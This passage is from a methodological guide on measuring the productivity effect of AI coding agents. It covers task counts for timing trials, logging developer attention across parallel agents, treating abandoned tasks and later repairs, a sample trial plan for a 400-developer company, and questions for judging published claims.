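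### How many tasks a timing trial needs

A timing trial needs far fewer people. The confidence interval that Becker and colleagues published for METR's first trial implies that the logarithm of task time had a standard deviation of about 0.62 after they adjusted for developers' forecasts. To detect a 10% rise in output per hour, a similar trial needs

tasks per condition = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.62² ÷ (ln 1.1)² ≈ 660

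That is about 1,330 tasks in total. At METR's average of 15 tasks per developer and two hours per task, 86 developers could do them in about 31 hours each. The throughput trial needs 1,570 developers for half a year.

The calculation assumes that AI helps every developer equally. If the benefit varies, recruiting more developers is better than giving each developer more tasks. When Becker and colleagues accounted for the fact that they could have recruited different developers, one of their methods gave a somewhat wider interval.

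### Logging work when agents run in parallel

A study of coding agents should separately record the time the developer actively spends on the task, the elapsed time from start to merge, and the reviewer's time. A company that pays for hours cares most about the developer's active time, while a customer waiting for a fix cares about elapsed time.

METR (2026) counted the ten-minute windows in its transcripts that contained typed messages. This count measures a person's total attention but doesn't divide it between tasks. One way to divide it is to split each window equally among the tasks the person worked on in that window. Suppose that in one hour a developer types messages about task A in three windows, B in three and C in two, and that two of the windows include both A and B. Counting the full ten minutes for every task in a window gives 80 minutes of work in an hour. Splitting the shared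 windows gives 20 minutes to each task, for a total of 60.

A log of typed messages alone omits the time a developer spends reading the agent's code, which can be most of the work. The log should also include activity in the code editor and on review pages. Some messages logged as typed may come from other agents. METR checked 100 messages from its heaviest user and found no obvious mistakes, but that check is worth repeating wherever agents start other agents.

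When agents often run at the same time, researchers are safer not dividing a person's time between tasks. METR suggests that future trials let people work on several issues at once, or give them larger issues that several agents can share. Researchers can then assign a batch of tasks to one condition and record the total attention it took.

The log should also include the model version and each person's past use of the tool, to help separate the effects of better models from those of more practice. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reports that the records at the company that doubled its PRs didn't show which model a developer was using. Asking developers to recall their past use is less reliable than logging it. In METR's first trial, the apparent speedup among experienced Cursor users came from one developer. After publication, a second developer told the researchers that they were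 also experienced, with over 100 hours of use. Including that person's tasks changes the estimate from a speedup of about 25% to roughly zero.

### Unfinished tasks and later repairs

A study should analyze every task in the condition it was randomly assigned to, even if nobody finishes it. Suppose developers start ten tasks with an agent, finish nine in 18 hours, and abandon the tenth after 6 hours. Without the agent, they finish all ten in 25 hours. If the study counts only finished tasks, the average time is 2 hours with the agent and 2.5 hours without it. If it also counts the 6 hours spent on the abandoned task, the average with the agent rises to 2.67 hours per finished task, 7% more than without it.

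The reason a developer doesn't finish a task also matters. In METR's first trial, developers deliberately dropped 24 tasks, 11 of them because they were too hard and 5 because the work was no longer relevant. Dropping an irrelevant task is harmless if the developer would have dropped it in either condition. Somebody who doesn't know the condition should decide which tasks to exclude as irrelevant. Developers also didn't get to 13 other tasks, split almost evenly between the conditions. The slowdown was 21% among developers who left no tasks unfinished, so unfinished tasks probably didn't cause the slowdown.

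A sensible minimum is 90 days after the merge for a first measurement of repairs and 180 days for a final one, because bugs take time to surface and the ranking of agent and human code can reverse in the first two months. The study should follow every PR for the same period or use an analysis method that accounts for shorter follow-up. Because of the denominator problem, it should report repairs both per PR and per developer.

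Even a large trial that measures task completion time will provide little evidence about rare failures. It would need about 750 finished tasks in each condition to detect a doubling of the revert rate from 3% to 6%.

### A plan for a company of 400 developers

Suppose the company from the start of this section has 400 developers in 50 teams of eight. They already use AI tools, and the company is deciding whether to buy the $450 agent for all of them. A throughput trial with 200 people in each group could reliably detect a rise only if it were about 20% or more, so the plan is to base the purchase decision on task time and use PR counts to track what happens afterward.

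| Element | Plan |
|---|---|
| Comparison | The new agent against the AI tools developers already have, with model versions fixed where possible |
| Preparation | Collect 26 weeks of records on PRs, reviews and repairs, and write down the analysis before seeing any results |
| Timing trial, weeks 1–8 | 80 developers each list 16 tasks of about two hours, sorted into four batches of similar length; chance decides which two batches get the new agent |
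| Primary outcome | Hours of attention per batch, including corrections after review and time on abandoned tasks |
| Paired outcome | Merge judgments on 350 tasks per condition, by reviewers who don't know the author or the tool |
| Decision rule | Buy if the whole confidence interval for time saved is above 6% and acceptance falls by less than 5 percentage points |
| Rollout, if the company buys | 25 teams chosen at random get the agent in week 9, and the other 25 in week 21 |
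| Rollout outcomes | Merged PRs per developer, reviewers' hours, reverts and bug fixes |
| Follow-up | Repairs at 90 and 180 days after each merge |

The company should invite the 80 developers at random and record who declines, because a call for volunteers would attract enthusiasts. Nobody in this study has to give up AI, so fewer developers should refuse than in METR's trial.

If timing errors on the four tasks in a batch are independent, the trial can detect a time saving of about 10%. An estimated saving of 14% would have an interval from roughly 7% to 20%, which would justify the purchase. An estimate of 8% would not be enough to decide, so the company would have to extend the trial or buy licences for a few teams and keep measuring.

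The rollout is too small to measure the gain in pull requests well. Over 12 weeks, with whole teams assigned together, it could reliably detect only a rise of about 24% or more. Its main purpose is to find out early whether reviewers are falling behind. The company should wait for the repair data before it changes its hiring plans.

### Questions to ask of a published claim

1. **What did the researchers count?** Similar names can hide different measures. Wittig and colleagues note that the time until a reviewer approves a PR isn't the time until it merges, which may come later.
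2. **What was the comparison?** A gain over no AI and a gain over last year's AI tools are different results.
3. **Is it the effect of the offer or of use?** The offer effect is usually smaller.
4. **Which people and tasks are missing?** Look for refusals, withheld tasks and unfinished work.
5. **How wide is the interval?** Check whether the researchers treated thousands of lines or weeks from the same few people as independent.
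6. **What happened to review and repair?** A rise in output is hard to interpret if nobody measured the work it created for others.
7. **When was the study, and with which tools?** A result from early 2025 is about autocomplete and early agents, even if the paper came out much later.
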